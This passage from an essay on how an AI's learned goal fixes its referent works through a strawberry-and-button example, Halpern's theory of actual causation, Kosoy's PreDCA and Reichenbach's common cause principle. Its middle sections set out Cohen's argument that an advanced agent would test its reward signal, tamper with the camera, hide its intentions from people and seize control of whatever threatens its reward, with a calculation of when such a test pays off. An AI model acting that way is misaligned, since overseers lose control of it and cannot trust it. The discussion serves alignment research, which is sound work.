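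AC2 is the main condition, and if W is empty, it is the same as the second line of the difference-making rule. If W isn't empty, we change the candidate cause while holding the facts in W fixed as they were. Halpern motivates this with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. We blame Suzy because her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't, so the definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit.

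In the strawberry case, the fact to hold fixed is that no plastic strawberry was on the pedestal:

| Intervention | S | L | I | J | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(S=0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(S=0, L=0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AC1 holds because the strawberry was there and User2 pressed. AC2 holds because of the last row, where L keeps its actual value of 0. AC3 holds because S is a single variable. The real strawberry is therefore an actual cause of the press.

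The assistant's readiness is not a cause of User2's press. If we add a variable for whether the assistant is standing by and set it to absent, the real strawberry is still on the pedestal and User2 still presses, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The assistant's readiness would make a difference only if we removed the real strawberry, and AC2 doesn't allow that because the strawberry was actually there. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition did allow variables to be set to non-actual values, and they needed a further condition to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause.

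Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, argue that freezing facts is useful beyond a single example because it can isolate one causal route from another. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through the lender's prejudice about who repays. We can study the salary route alone by freezing the lender's view of the applicant's reliability. The strawberry also has two routes to the image, a direct one and one through the assistant, and freezing L isolates the direct one. Halpern and Pass summarise the definition this way: a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, conditional on some fact that is actually true.

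The definition is still widely used. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version and lists several rival refinements.

### The image and the judgement are causes too

The repair restores the strawberry as a cause without removing any others. Halpern proves that if an effect would not have happened without a single factor, that factor is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition. The image and the judgement are such factors whether or not an assistant is in the room, so they count as causes in both cases.

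*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives each cause a degree of responsibility, but this score doesn't favor Suzy's throw over the later impact of her rock. The score is 1 divided by the total number of variables in the cause and variables we have to hold fixed. The throw and the impact both score 1/2, because each is one variable and requires holding one other fixed (Billy's rock not hitting).

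In the strawberry case, it gives higher scores to the later causes. The strawberry scores 1/2 because we have to freeze L, while the image and the judgement score 1 because they need no freezing. As with probabilities, grading the causes by strength shifts the choice of cause towards the button.

### Two strawberries on one pedestal

Suppose User1 puts out two real strawberries side by side. Removing either one leaves the other, so neither makes a difference to the press. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis reserves the word for symmetrical cases and uses "preemption" for those where only one of the candidates causes the effect.

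Freezing facts doesn't help here, because User2 still presses if we remove the left-hand strawberry and keep the right-hand one as it was. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is the pair, and each strawberry is only "part of a cause". Halpern gives the parallel case of a forest that burns after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, where either would have been enough. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, each is a cause by itself.

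If the pair were taken literally as the goal, the AI would always put out two strawberries. This problem is easy to avoid because S means that at least one real strawberry is on the pedestal, whichever one it is. Setting S to 0 therefore removes both strawberries and prevents the press. The goal is not about individual strawberries, so the designer has no reason to give each one its own variable.

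A real strawberry beside a plastic one is a worse case for the definition. S and L then need separate variables, and the cause is again the pair, with the plastic strawberry contributing as much as the real one. That may be fair, since User2 can see both. But if the plastic one is moved behind the real one, where the camera can't see it, then intuitively only the real strawberry caused the press. The equation for I hasn't changed, so the definition still counts the pair as the cause.

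To get the intuitive answer, we have to add variables for whether light from each strawberry reaches the camera. Light from the plastic one reaches it only if the real one isn't in the way. If we hold fixed the fact that no light arrived from the plastic strawberry and remove the real one, User2 doesn't press. Hitchcock worries about a similar fix for a case with two poisons that act at different speeds, because it relies on physiological processes that nobody mentioned or thinks about when judging which poison killed the victim.

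Extra variables can also break a genuine tie between causes, so that only one of them counts. In the forest fire example, Halpern adds a variable that is 1 when there is a match but no lightning. Holding it at 0 makes the lightning a cause of the fire, and the match is no longer part of any cause. We could use the same method to make either the left-hand or the right-hand strawberry the only cause of the press. Halpern considers this a strength of the definition, because the variables in a model show what the modeller cares about. It is a problem for a rule about reference, because we hoped to learn from the causes what the teachers care about.

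The choice of variables also limits what the rule can find. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that lightning can't be counted as the cause of a fire in a model that has no variable for it. Similarly, if an AI's model contains pixel patterns and buttons but no strawberries, the rule can't make a strawberry the referent. The paper adds that once someone has chosen suitable variables, there should be an objective fact about which equations connect them, so the arbitrariness is in the choice of variables.

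### What counts as normal

Even with the variables fixed, the equations don't settle every case. Suppose the assistant switches on a fan next to the camera. A friend who wants to make the assistant look useful then sprays fog at the lens, and wouldn't have done so without the fan. The fan blows the fog away, the view stays clear and User2 presses. (Hitchcock's original has a bodyguard, an antidote and a friend with poison.)

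If we hold the fog fixed and switch off the fan, User2 sees nothing, so under the definition, switching on the fan caused the press. Many people would say it did not, because without the fan there would have been no fog.

The equations for this story have the same form as those for the assistant's backup. The view is clear if the fan is on or there is no fog, and there is no fog only if the fan is off. The fan corresponds to the real strawberry and the absence of fog to the plastic one. A definition that uses only the equations must treat the two stories alike. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded from other examples that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

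Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible situations by *normality*. We may use a situation to show that something is a cause only if that situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. The fan counts as a cause only because of a situation in which the friend sprays fog with no fan running, which contradicts the friend's plan. If we rule that situation out as abnormal, the fan no longer counts as a cause.

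The same test could also rule out the real strawberry as a cause of the press. The strawberry counts as a cause because of a situation in which the pedestal is empty and the assistant does nothing. If "normal" describes what happens when nobody interferes, an empty pedestal is normal. But if it includes people doing their jobs, an assistant who ignores an empty pedestal is abnormal, and the strawberry no longer counts as a cause.

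Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, finds a similar weakness in the work of Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who have published seven definitions of actual causation. Their later definitions use a condition on which events are deviant to distinguish preemption from cases like a railway switch, where the train arrives whichever track it takes. Beckers shows that these definitions get preemption wrong when the backup process isn't deviant.

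Halpern and Hitchcock want their ranking to be flexible, because people disagree about causes even when they agree on the facts. For example, a neighbour doesn't water a homeowner's flowers during a hot, dry spell, and the flowers die. Some philosophers count the neighbour's failure as a cause and others count only the weather. Each opinion can be reproduced with a different ranking. This flexibility is useful for describing human judgements, but it means the AI has to know which ranking its teachers use before it can work out what they were teaching.

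### No one covered the camera

The flowers example introduces the last kind of counterexample, which involves absences. User2 would not have pressed if someone had covered the camera, so the fact that nobody covered it satisfies the rule. The same is true of the facts that nobody cut the power and nobody lured User2 out of the room. All three absences are also actual causes, by Halpern's proof about single factors.

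One response is that absences don't cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Armstrong's view that every causal situation develops through positive factors alone. A designer could rule out absences as referents on this basis, but some goals are about absences. If User2 presses whenever there are no wasps on the pedestal, the AI should learn to keep wasps off it.

Lewis goes to the other extreme and accepts all the absences as causes. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) discusses his remark that an absence of nerve gas is keeping us alive now. Lewis thinks such claims are true but usually not worth making. This explains why nobody mentions the uncovered camera, but it doesn't help a rule that uses all the causes, including those nobody would mention.

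Hitchcock proposes a more selective test that uses *default* values, the ones we expect when nothing intervenes. If the strawberry is absent, which is its default, the image, the judgement and the press also return to their defaults. The camera's default is to be uncovered, but User2 still presses in that case, because of the strawberry. Hitchcock calls the press's dependence on the camera "parasitic" and leaves open whether it is real causation.

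A designer could exclude parasitic dependence. This would rule out the camera, but the image and the judgement would still pass the test. The test also gives different answers for similar equipment. If the camera has a normally closed shutter, an open shutter departs from the default and counts as a full cause. The test would also exclude the absence of wasps if that is the pedestal's default state.

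### The gardener and the Queen

Contrastivists hope to account for causation by absences by naming the alternatives. In their usual example, a gardener naps instead of watering the plants, and the plants die. According to Weslake, in *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation*, Schaffer thinks a phrase such as "the gardener's not watering the plants" refers to what the gardener actually did and supplies watering as the contrast. The claim then means that the gardener's napping rather than watering caused the plants to die rather than survive. *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* discusses a related view, on which "napping" and "not watering" describe the same event.

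But the Queen didn't water the plants either. If she had, they would have lived, so the contrastive formula implies that her performing royal duties rather than watering the plants also caused them to die. *Contrastive Causation* uses this case to argue that contrasts settle little unless we can say which ones are admissible. The formula treats the gardener's watering and the Queen's alike, though only the gardener's is an admissible alternative. The talk concludes that context determines which alternatives are admissible, and that the contrasts are redundant once we have specified the context.

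Weslake raises a different objection with an example from Sartorio. The Prince of Wales has promised to water the Queen's plant but eats a biscuit instead and gets a stomach ache. If he hadn't eaten the biscuit, he would have gone for a walk in the cold and got a stomach ache anyway. The claim that his failure to water the plant caused the ache sounds false. On Schaffer's reading, however, it means that eating the biscuit rather than watering the plant caused the ache. That is true, since he would have felt fine if he had watered the plant.

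Weslake concludes that Schaffer is wrong about what ordinary sentences mean, but still accepts the contrastive test as a sufficient condition for causation. This limits the damage to the difference-making rule, since a designer who writes down v and v* isn't interpreting anyone's sentence. The Queen case is the more serious problem, because the designer has to choose the alternatives before applying the test.

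Lavelle and colleagues defend a contrastive theory of explanation. They distinguish contrasting an event with something that merely could have happened from contrasting two things that both happened. If one twin gets scurvy at sea and the other doesn't, we can compare their actual diets. Their defence suits training well because some trials end in a press and others don't, so we can compare actual trials. This comparison excludes the uncovered camera, which was also uncovered on the scarf trials, just as List and Menzies's conditions excluded the lamp above the pedestal. It also excludes the Queen's absence.

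This works only for absences that hold in every trial. If someone sometimes covers the camera while a strawberry is on the pedestal, those trials end without a press, and "strawberry in front of an uncovered camera" fits the labels better than "strawberry". "Strawberry-like image" fits them too, without mentioning the camera.

### One trial or many

A learned goal usually comes from many trials, so we may not need to judge what caused the outcome in each one. Hitchcock points out that we can already use a causal model to work out which interventions would lead to which outcomes. We need judgements about actual causes mainly to decide, after the event, who or what was responsible. An AI with a goal has to know what to bring about, and the general pattern seems more useful for that.

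We can see how much backups disturb the pattern by imagining 1,000 trials with perfectly reliable mechanisms, half with a real strawberry and half with a scarf. The assistant stands by only on strawberry trials. The table gives the number of trials on which switching a variable between 1 and 0 would change whether User2 presses.

| Trials with the assistant standing by | Strawberry | Strawberry, with L frozen | Image |
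|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An occasional backup is not a problem, but with a permanent backup, removing the strawberry would not have prevented any of the presses that occurred. Holding L fixed at its actual value solves this problem, so that step in AC2 is still useful when the rule covers many trials.

Freezing variables has a drawback, though. Over many trials, the designer can handle the fan without a theory of normality, because the fog comes and goes with the fan, so switching the fan on or off never changes whether User2 presses. But if the designer also freezes the fog, switching the fan does change whether User2 presses. The two stories share the same equations, so the designer can't work out from them which variables to freeze and has to specify this separately. If possible, it would be simpler to send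 the assistant home for some of the strawberry trials.

The discussion above covers only backups that never act. If the real strawberries run out and the assistant puts out a plastic one, the problem is how broad the goal is, not preemption. The same is true when a real and a plastic strawberry always appear together.

If the AI learns from a single demonstration, it has no pattern across trials to rely on, so preemption, overdetermination and the uncovered camera all matter again. The designer then needs a theory of actual causation, which involves choosing which variables to include and what counts as normal. More trials make such a theory much less necessary, but they are not evidence against the goal referring to the image or the judgement, because both make a difference on all 1,000 trials whatever the assistant does.

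## Keeping the referent fixed when the AI can change the causes

During training, User1 chooses the objects and the AI only watches. Once the AI can act, it can change what makes the button go down. If it builds a robot that holds the button, the referent of its goal then depends on which situation the designer uses as the background u in the difference-making rule.

On the *fixed reading*, u is the situation during training. We work out once what made the difference to the presses, and the answer stays the same whatever the AI does later. On the *shifting reading*, u is the situation the AI is in now, so the answer can change when the AI changes its surroundings.

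### How the shifting reading collapses into the button

Once the robot is holding the button down, its push (X=1) satisfies the rule and the strawberry doesn't, so the AI has already met its goal.

Every other trick for getting the button down works just as well. Let V be any yes-or-no variable that makes a difference to whether the button goes down. If the button is down, V must have the value that the AI is supposed to bring about under the rule, since the other value would have left the button up. If the button is up, V must have the wrong value. So the AI meets its goal exactly when the button goes down, however that happens. The rule doesn't allow the observation to be its own referent, but on the shifting reading the AI behaves as if the observation were the referent.

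The only exception is an overdetermined press. If the robot is holding the button while User2 is also pressing it for a real strawberry, the rule gives no referent. If anything, this gives the AI a reason to keep real strawberries away from User2.

### Fixing a reference with a causal description

In his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke distinguished two uses of a description. A description can give the meaning of a word, so that in any situation the word applies to whatever fits the description there. It can also fix the word's reference, which means we use the description once to pick something out, and the word keeps referring to that thing even in situations where the description doesn't fit it.

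One of Kripke's examples is the planet Neptune. In the 1840s the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Suppose he introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet was causing the disturbance. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it would not have disturbed Uranus. Some other body might have done so instead, but that body would not have been Neptune.

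Le Verrier's description is very close to the difference-making rule, since it picks out whatever made the difference to the observations of Uranus. On the fixed reading, the rule picks out a goal the way Le Verrier picked out a planet. On the shifting reading, it is as if "Neptune" meant "whatever is disturbing Uranus", so someone could visit Neptune by parking a very heavy spaceship next to Uranus.

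Fixing the reference leaves the choice of causal link where it was, because the strawberry, the image and the judgement all made a difference in training. The choice matters a good deal once the AI can interfere:

| What the AI does | Shifting reading | Fixed on the judgement | Fixed on the image | Fixed on the strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts out a real strawberry | Goal met | Goal met | Goal met | Goal met |
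| Puts out a convincing plastic one | Goal met | Goal met | Goal met | Not met |
| Rewires User2 to judge that there is a strawberry | Goal met | Goal met | Not met | Not met |
| Builds a robot to press the button | Goal met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

"User2's judgement" is ambiguous. It could mean what User2 judges now, or what she would have judged as she was during training. If the goal refers to the second, the AI gains nothing by rewiring her, although it can still fool her.

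### When does training end?

The fixed reading needs a date after which new causes no longer count. Dretske proposed such a limit for minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a brain state acquires the function of responding to dogs during a learning period, while a teacher trains the learner to tell real dogs from foxes, stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs in good light. The learning period ends once the state has this function. If a fox triggers the state later, the learner has made a mistake, and the state is still about dogs.

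Fodor objected in 1984 that there is no principled point at which learning ends. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for some time while working out what it means, and perhaps they never completely stop learning. The objection seems less serious for an AI, because engineers can record exactly when a training run finished. But any cutoff date is somewhat arbitrary if User2 keeps giving feedback and the AI keeps learning from it.

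Fodor also objected that the limit doesn't exclude the fox. Suppose a fox triggers the learner's "dog" state just after the learning period ends. If the same fox had turned up just before the end, it would have triggered the state then too. So we could equally say that the learner had learned "dog or fox" and is now correct. To rule this out, we would have to mention what the teacher meant, which a purely causal theory can't do.

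This objection applies fully to the strawberry example. A plastic strawberry on the last day of training would have fooled User2 as easily as one on the day after. A designer can't respond by ignoring everything that could have happened but didn't, because the second line of the difference-making rule is about what would have happened if V had a different value. The designer could allow only values that occurred in training, but this excludes plastic strawberries only if User1 never showed one.

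The date also matters because an AI that can act before the cut-off can help to choose its own goal. If it used a robot to press the button in the last 500 training trials, it would make the robot a difference-maker in training. The cut-off should therefore come before the AI can interfere, but people can't give feedback on the AI's behaviour until it acts.

### Why an AI might test the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that learns about its goal from its observations. If we send it a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied us. They argue that no observation can refute this conclusion.

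In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the AI receives that number as its reward. Two models then fit all the AI's past data equally well. In the *distal model*, reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal model*, it equals the number the camera sees. Cohen took these names from the distality problem in philosophy.

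The AI can test the models by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper rather than the one on the box, which refutes the distal model. An AI that wants as much reward as possible will then try to control what the camera sees. This would be reward tampering, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses with causal diagrams.

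Cohen defends each of the argument's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table draws on both the essay and the interview.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it might fail, according to Cohen |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human | Narrow tasks that require no learning on the job |
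| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and weighs the costs and benefits of learning | Agents designed to be pessimistic, or to stay close to human behaviour |
| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model | An agent that has only ever seen chess boards |
| 4. It can test the two models cheaply | Agents that care only about the next few rewards, or that have stopped learning |
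| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough options | An agent shut in a sealed room with its operator |
| 6. It can beat a weaker player at any game where winning is possible | Hardly anywhere |

Assumptions 1 to 4 imply that the AI will run the test, and assumptions 5 and 6 concern what it does with the result. People who noticed paper over the camera would probably switch the AI off, so Cohen expects it to hide its intentions until it can take control of whatever could threaten its reward.

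A small calculation with the strawberry case shows how Assumptions 2 to 4 work together. Suppose the AI gives probability p to the proximal model, on which any press brings a reward, and 1 − p to the distal model, on which only a real strawberry does. Fetching a strawberry brings a reward nine times out of ten on either model, and a robot always gets the button pressed. There are n trials left. If the AI just fetches strawberries, it expects 0.9n rewards. If it spends one trial testing the robot and then does whatever works best, it expects

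pn + (1 − p) × 0.9(n − 1)

The test is worth running when n, the number of trials left, is greater than 9(1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the AI gives to the proximal model. If the two models are equally likely, that means more than nine trials, so an AI that looks only five trials ahead wouldn't run the test. An AI that gives the proximal model a one-in-a-billion chance of being true would run it only if it had more than about nine billion trials left.

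### Does the AI want reward at all?

Alex Turner makes the best-known objection in his post *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that training uses reward to select among ways of behaving and need not produce an agent that wants reward. Cohen's interviewer compares this to breeding dogs. If a breeder always picks the dog that does best at some task, the dogs may get very good at it without learning that anyone is selecting them.

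Cohen replies with the example of an AI that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out from the score what each game requires, so it must treat the score as evidence about its goal. Cohen accepts that an AI trained only on chess might simply have the goal of winning at chess, but treats this case as an exception, because most economically useful work involves the real world, and an AI that already models computers and cameras needs little more to represent the proximal model.

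A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that an agent can consider the proximal model without adopting it as a goal. For example, a monk may realise that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, and refuse them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen answered that the agent's deeper motives don't matter, because the first four assumptions still hold if it refines its idea of success by watching reward and then pursues success.

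Cohen seems right about agents that keep treating reward as evidence about their goal. But the monk already has a goal and doesn't treat reward as evidence about it, so he learns nothing new about that goal when he discovers which drugs feel good.

### What a fixed referent changes

An AI with a fixed referent is in the monk's position. It might be unsure whether the presses in training were about strawberries or the button, but either way it should expect a robot to be able to push the button now. The AI would therefore learn nothing about its goal from the experiment, so it has no reason to run it.

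Cohen's essay makes a similar point about algorithms that stop learning, which cannot run this kind of experiment. Cohen expects few developers to choose such algorithms, because continual learning is so useful. The fixed reading is less restrictive because it lets the AI keep learning. Astronomers went on learning about Neptune after Le Verrier picked it out, and an AI could likewise treat User1's later remarks as evidence about what mattered in training. The remarks would improve its knowledge of the referent without changing the referent itself.

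This removes the incentive to test but not the ambiguity that made a test attractive. Strawberries and presses went together almost perfectly in training, so an AI that can't separate them has to rely on the probabilities it started with. Suppose it gives each an even chance of being the goal. Showing User2 a real strawberry achieves both possible goals, while showing a plastic one achieves only the press, so the AI will prefer real strawberries as long as they are easy to get. If its chance of finding one falls to 40% in winter, the AI should switch to a plastic strawberry that always gets a press, because that has a 50% chance of achieving the goal.

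Cohen points out that if the designers covered the camera themselves during training to separate the two models, they would also have to tell the AI to ignore the false reward, for example by pressing a second button. A slightly different proximal model would then fit the data perfectly, one in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the second button. Each such trick makes the proximal model a little more complicated. Cohen thinks that enough of them might lead an AI to dismiss it, and would like someone to find out whether this is practical.

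A fixed referent also preserves the teachers' mistakes. If every "real" strawberry in the training set was wax, the causal rule makes the goal about wax, and User1 can't change this by putting out real fruit after the cut-off.

### Anchoring the goal in the people who made the AI

So far the designer has had to specify when the referent becomes fixed. In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, outlined PreDCA (*Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance*), a protocol that would use the AI's origin instead. The goal refers to what certain people wanted, and the AI identifies these people by their role in bringing it into existence.

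PreDCA uses a theory from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. In an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy motivates the theory with an AI whose hypotheses are all about its own observations. If someone throws a towel over its camera, this AI might seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. That hypothesis is simple to describe in terms of pixels but extremely complicated in terms of physics, since nothing is physically special about this camera or this towel.

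Kosoy and Appel's agents therefore describe the whole universe from the outside and then look for the place where their own source code is running. This might also help with the distality problem, because a cause would no longer seem simple just because it is close to the AI's sensors.

The *bridge transform* is the mathematical step for determining which programs are running in a given universe. Roughly, a program is running if the world would have been different had the program produced a different output. For example, if a computer is checking whether a large number is prime, a different result would change what appears on its screen.

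Kosoy uses these tools to define a precursor. Let G be the AI, H another agent, and Θ a hypothesis about the universe. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

> H is a precursor of G in Θ if there is some policy σ such that, if H had followed σ, G's source code would not run.

The precursor condition is a difference-making condition in which the effect is the AI's existence and the contrast is its non-existence. It also keeps the referent fixed. Suppose the AI rewires User2 so that she cares only about button presses. User2 before the rewiring is a precursor, but the rewired User2 isn't, because nothing she does could have prevented the AI from existing. A more agreeable user built by the AI wouldn't count either, because an agent whose existence depends on the AI's policy isn't a precursor.

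### What did the precursors want?

Once the AI has found a precursor, it has to infer a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the precursor wants it. Kosoy starts by measuring how well H's behaviour serves a candidate function U:

g(H | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U as H's own policy)

If one random policy in 1,000 would do as well, g is about 10. The AI also has to penalize complicated utility functions, because otherwise it could explain any behaviour perfectly by supposing that H wanted to behave in exactly that way. The probability of U is proportional to 2^(g(H | U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. To be equally probable, a function that takes 20 more bits to describe has to make H's behaviour look about a million times more exceptional.

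The penalty for description length may be too small. One reader of the proposal considered a utility function that is 1 if H acts exactly as a copy of H's brain would, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that describing the brain takes b bits, H makes n yes-or-no choices, and all policies are equally likely. A random policy matches every choice with probability 2^−n, so this function scores n − b. With enough choices, it outscores any sensible function that leaves some of them open. The AI would then conclude that User2 wanted above all to act exactly as she did, which is like choosing the button over the strawberry. A different distribution over random policies might avoid this problem, and the reader was unsure how serious the problem was.

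### Finding the user among the precursors

The definition of a precursor is extremely broad. It includes the engineer who started the AI, but also the engineer's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and any distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago. Like Lewis's account of causation, it doesn't discriminate among causes, except that only agents qualify. This excludes the power cable and User2's optic nerve.

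To find the user, Kosoy proposes measuring how closely each agent interacts with the AI. We imagine the AI taking random actions at some point and measure the *mutual information* between those actions and what another agent observes later. This is the number of bits the observations reveal about the actions. Because the actions are random, they have no common cause with the observations, so any mutual information must come from the actions' effects.

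Suppose the AI displays one of eight symbols at random. Someone who reads the screen receives three bits. Someone in the next room who hears only which half of the list the symbol was in receives one bit, and the aliens receive none for a very long time. Kosoy looks for agents that the AI can affect and that can affect the AI in return within a short time t. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor with the smallest t.

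The return path is less clear, since the AI's sensors don't pick up every signal in the user's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t and choosing the agent that meets the condition at the highest level of mutual information. The precursor test is still needed, because without it the AI could create a new agent, put it in front of the screen and treat it as the user.

### Counterfactuals that contradict the hypothesis

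The definition has a technical problem in the most ordinary case, where Θ implies that the engineer created the AI. To test whether she is a precursor, we have to suppose that she didn't create it, which contradicts Θ. In Kosoy's framework this produces an inconsistent hypothesis, and it isn't clear what to do with it. So the AI may be unable to detect its maker under a hypothesis that completely specifies who made it.

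The framework normally avoids this because it represents some uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Economists call uncertainty without definite probabilities *Knightian*. An AI can leave its own future actions open in this way, so it can suppose that it will do one thing or another without contradicting itself. But it can't safely assume that its hypotheses leave the engineer's past actions open too.

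Kosoy suggests the problem might not arise in practice, because a hypothesis that fully specifies the engineer's behaviour could be too complicated for the AI to give it much weight. A more direct solution is to use *coarsenings* of Θ, which are hypotheses that leave open some of what Θ specifies. A good coarsening would keep most of Θ but leave open whether the engineer created the AI, and we could then suppose that she didn't. In the fuller version, Kosoy weights every coarsening of Θ by the AI's prior, applies the counterfactual to all of them together and rescales the result.

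Interventions on a causal graph avoid the contradiction in a similar way, by dropping one equation. But the graph already determines which equation to drop, while with coarsenings, what to drop depends on which coarsenings are simple.

### Soto's critique

Martín Soto argued that the bridge transform finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, whether or not those programs are running. Suppose one program tries to prove a mathematical theory consistent and another tries to prove it inconsistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail. So even if only the first is running, supposing a different output for the second implies a different physical world, and the second seems to be running too.

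Kosoy replied that functionally equivalent programs count as the same program, so a program that does everything an uploaded human mind does is also an uploaded human. Soto then imagined a program that simulates a person in a room, gives them an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the theory, and reports whether they scream. An ordinary proof search could produce the same one-bit answer, so Soto asked whether running the search would mean that a person exists. Kosoy said it would not, because a simulated person produces many other outputs along the way, and the proof search contains no information about those. Soto accepted this.

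They disagreed for longer about simulations. An AI might consider the hypothesis that it is inside a simulation, in which case whoever runs the simulation would also be a precursor and might count as the user. PreDCA originally included a classifier to discard hypotheses with suspicious precursors. Soto doubted that any classifier could handle so many hypotheses, some of which would contain precursors that closely resemble humans.

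Kosoy had come to think that the classifier might not be necessary, because the user-detection step already does much of what the classifier was for. A simulation that matches the AI's observations has to compute the user responding to the AI, so the simulator can't have a tighter loop with the AI than the user does. Soto suggested that a simulator could slightly delay the user in ways the AI can't yet detect. Kosoy replied that a small delay would still leave the user within the threshold, and that the AI should discard any hypothesis that contains several users or none. Kosoy was more concerned about simulations in which the user is too crude to be detected as an agent, and thought these might require a new definition. The reply seems to answer Soto's objection, but it depends on theorems that Kosoy still hoped to prove.

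Soto's remaining worry, which applies to any fixed reading, is that if the AI adopts what its makers wanted at one moment, their biases and confusions could shape the future permanently. Kosoy didn't consider this a serious concern, and Soto acknowledged that the makers' values could include letting later generations decide. But Kosoy does list a related weakness, which is that once the AI is confident that it has identified its precursors and their values, it will defer to the users only as far as those values require. If the AI has made a mistake, the users may not be able to correct it.

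### A maker with a backup

Preemption also causes trouble for PreDCA. Suppose an engineer starts the AI, but a colleague would have run the same program if she hadn't. The AI's existence then didn't depend on her starting it. She still counts as a precursor, because the definition requires only that *some* policy of hers would have prevented the AI, such as changing her colleague's password and not starting the program herself.

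Now suppose the engineer has no way to stop the backup, a server on another continent that will run the program at midnight unless someone has already started it. None of her policies would have prevented the AI from existing, so she isn't a precursor. The person who set up the server isn't one either, if they had no way to stop the engineer.

We can't easily avoid this by treating the copy on the server as a different AI, because the definition depends only on whether the source code runs. Soto also notes that the framework has no well-defined way to count how many copies of a program are running. If no other precursor qualifies as the user, a sensible precaution forces the AI to discard a true hypothesis.

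Halpern's treatment of backups suggests that we could hold fixed the fact that the server never ran the program, and then ask whether the engineer could have prevented the AI. She could have, by not starting it. More things would then count as precursors, but the mutual-information test already has to distinguish the user from other precursors, including the cat. A harder problem is that Θ implies the server would have run the program if the engineer hadn't. Supposing that it didn't contradicts Θ a second time, so the coarsening now has to leave open both what the engineer did and how the server would have responded.

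## Finding the referent as the common cause of several observations

So far the difference-making rule has used only one observation, the button press. Every link between the strawberry and the press makes a difference to the press, which creates the distality problem. Now suppose the AI has three sensors: a camera, a scale under the pedestal and a detector for the smell of strawberries. Changing the picture makes no difference to the scale, and changing the weight makes no difference to the smell detector. The strawberry makes a difference to all three, so perhaps the goal should refer to whatever explains why their readings agree.

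### Reichenbach's principle

The underlying idea is the *common cause principle*, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out in *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to the principle, if two events occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, then something else causes both. When two lamps go out at the same moment, for example, we look for a blown fuse, because two bulbs rarely burn out together.

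A common cause C has to raise the probability of both events, A and B, and it has to screen them off from each other. The correlation follows from these conditions:

P(A and B) − P(A) P(B) = P(C) [1 − P(C)] × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

As long as C sometimes happens and sometimes doesn't, every factor on the right is positive, so A and B occur together more often than they would by chance.

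Suppose half the trials have a strawberry, and each sensor makes its mistakes independently of the others:

| Sensor | Chance of a positive reading with a strawberry | Chance without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Scale | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Smell detector | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The camera and the scale both give positive readings on 43.75% of trials. If their readings were independent, that would happen on only 28.9%. The gap is 14.9 percentage points, as the formula gives (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.70).

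The scale and the smell detector remain correlated even when we know what the camera image looks like, so the image doesn't explain why they agree. In about one in ten trials with a strawberry-like image, there is no strawberry, and the scale and the smell detector both tend to be negative. The correlation disappears once we know whether there is a strawberry.

The third sensor matters because, with only a camera and a scale, the image would screen off the camera's reading from the scale's, just as the strawberry does. We could still reject the image because it doesn't cause the scale's reading, but we couldn't learn that from the correlations alone.

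A version of the difference-making rule for several observations could therefore be:

> The referent is a variable V that makes a difference to every observation and screens the observations off from one another.

This wording is a reconstruction that combines the earlier rule with Reichenbach's conditions. It avoids the result that the last link in the chain always makes the biggest difference, because the last link before the camera's reading makes no difference to the other two sensors.

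### A cause further back

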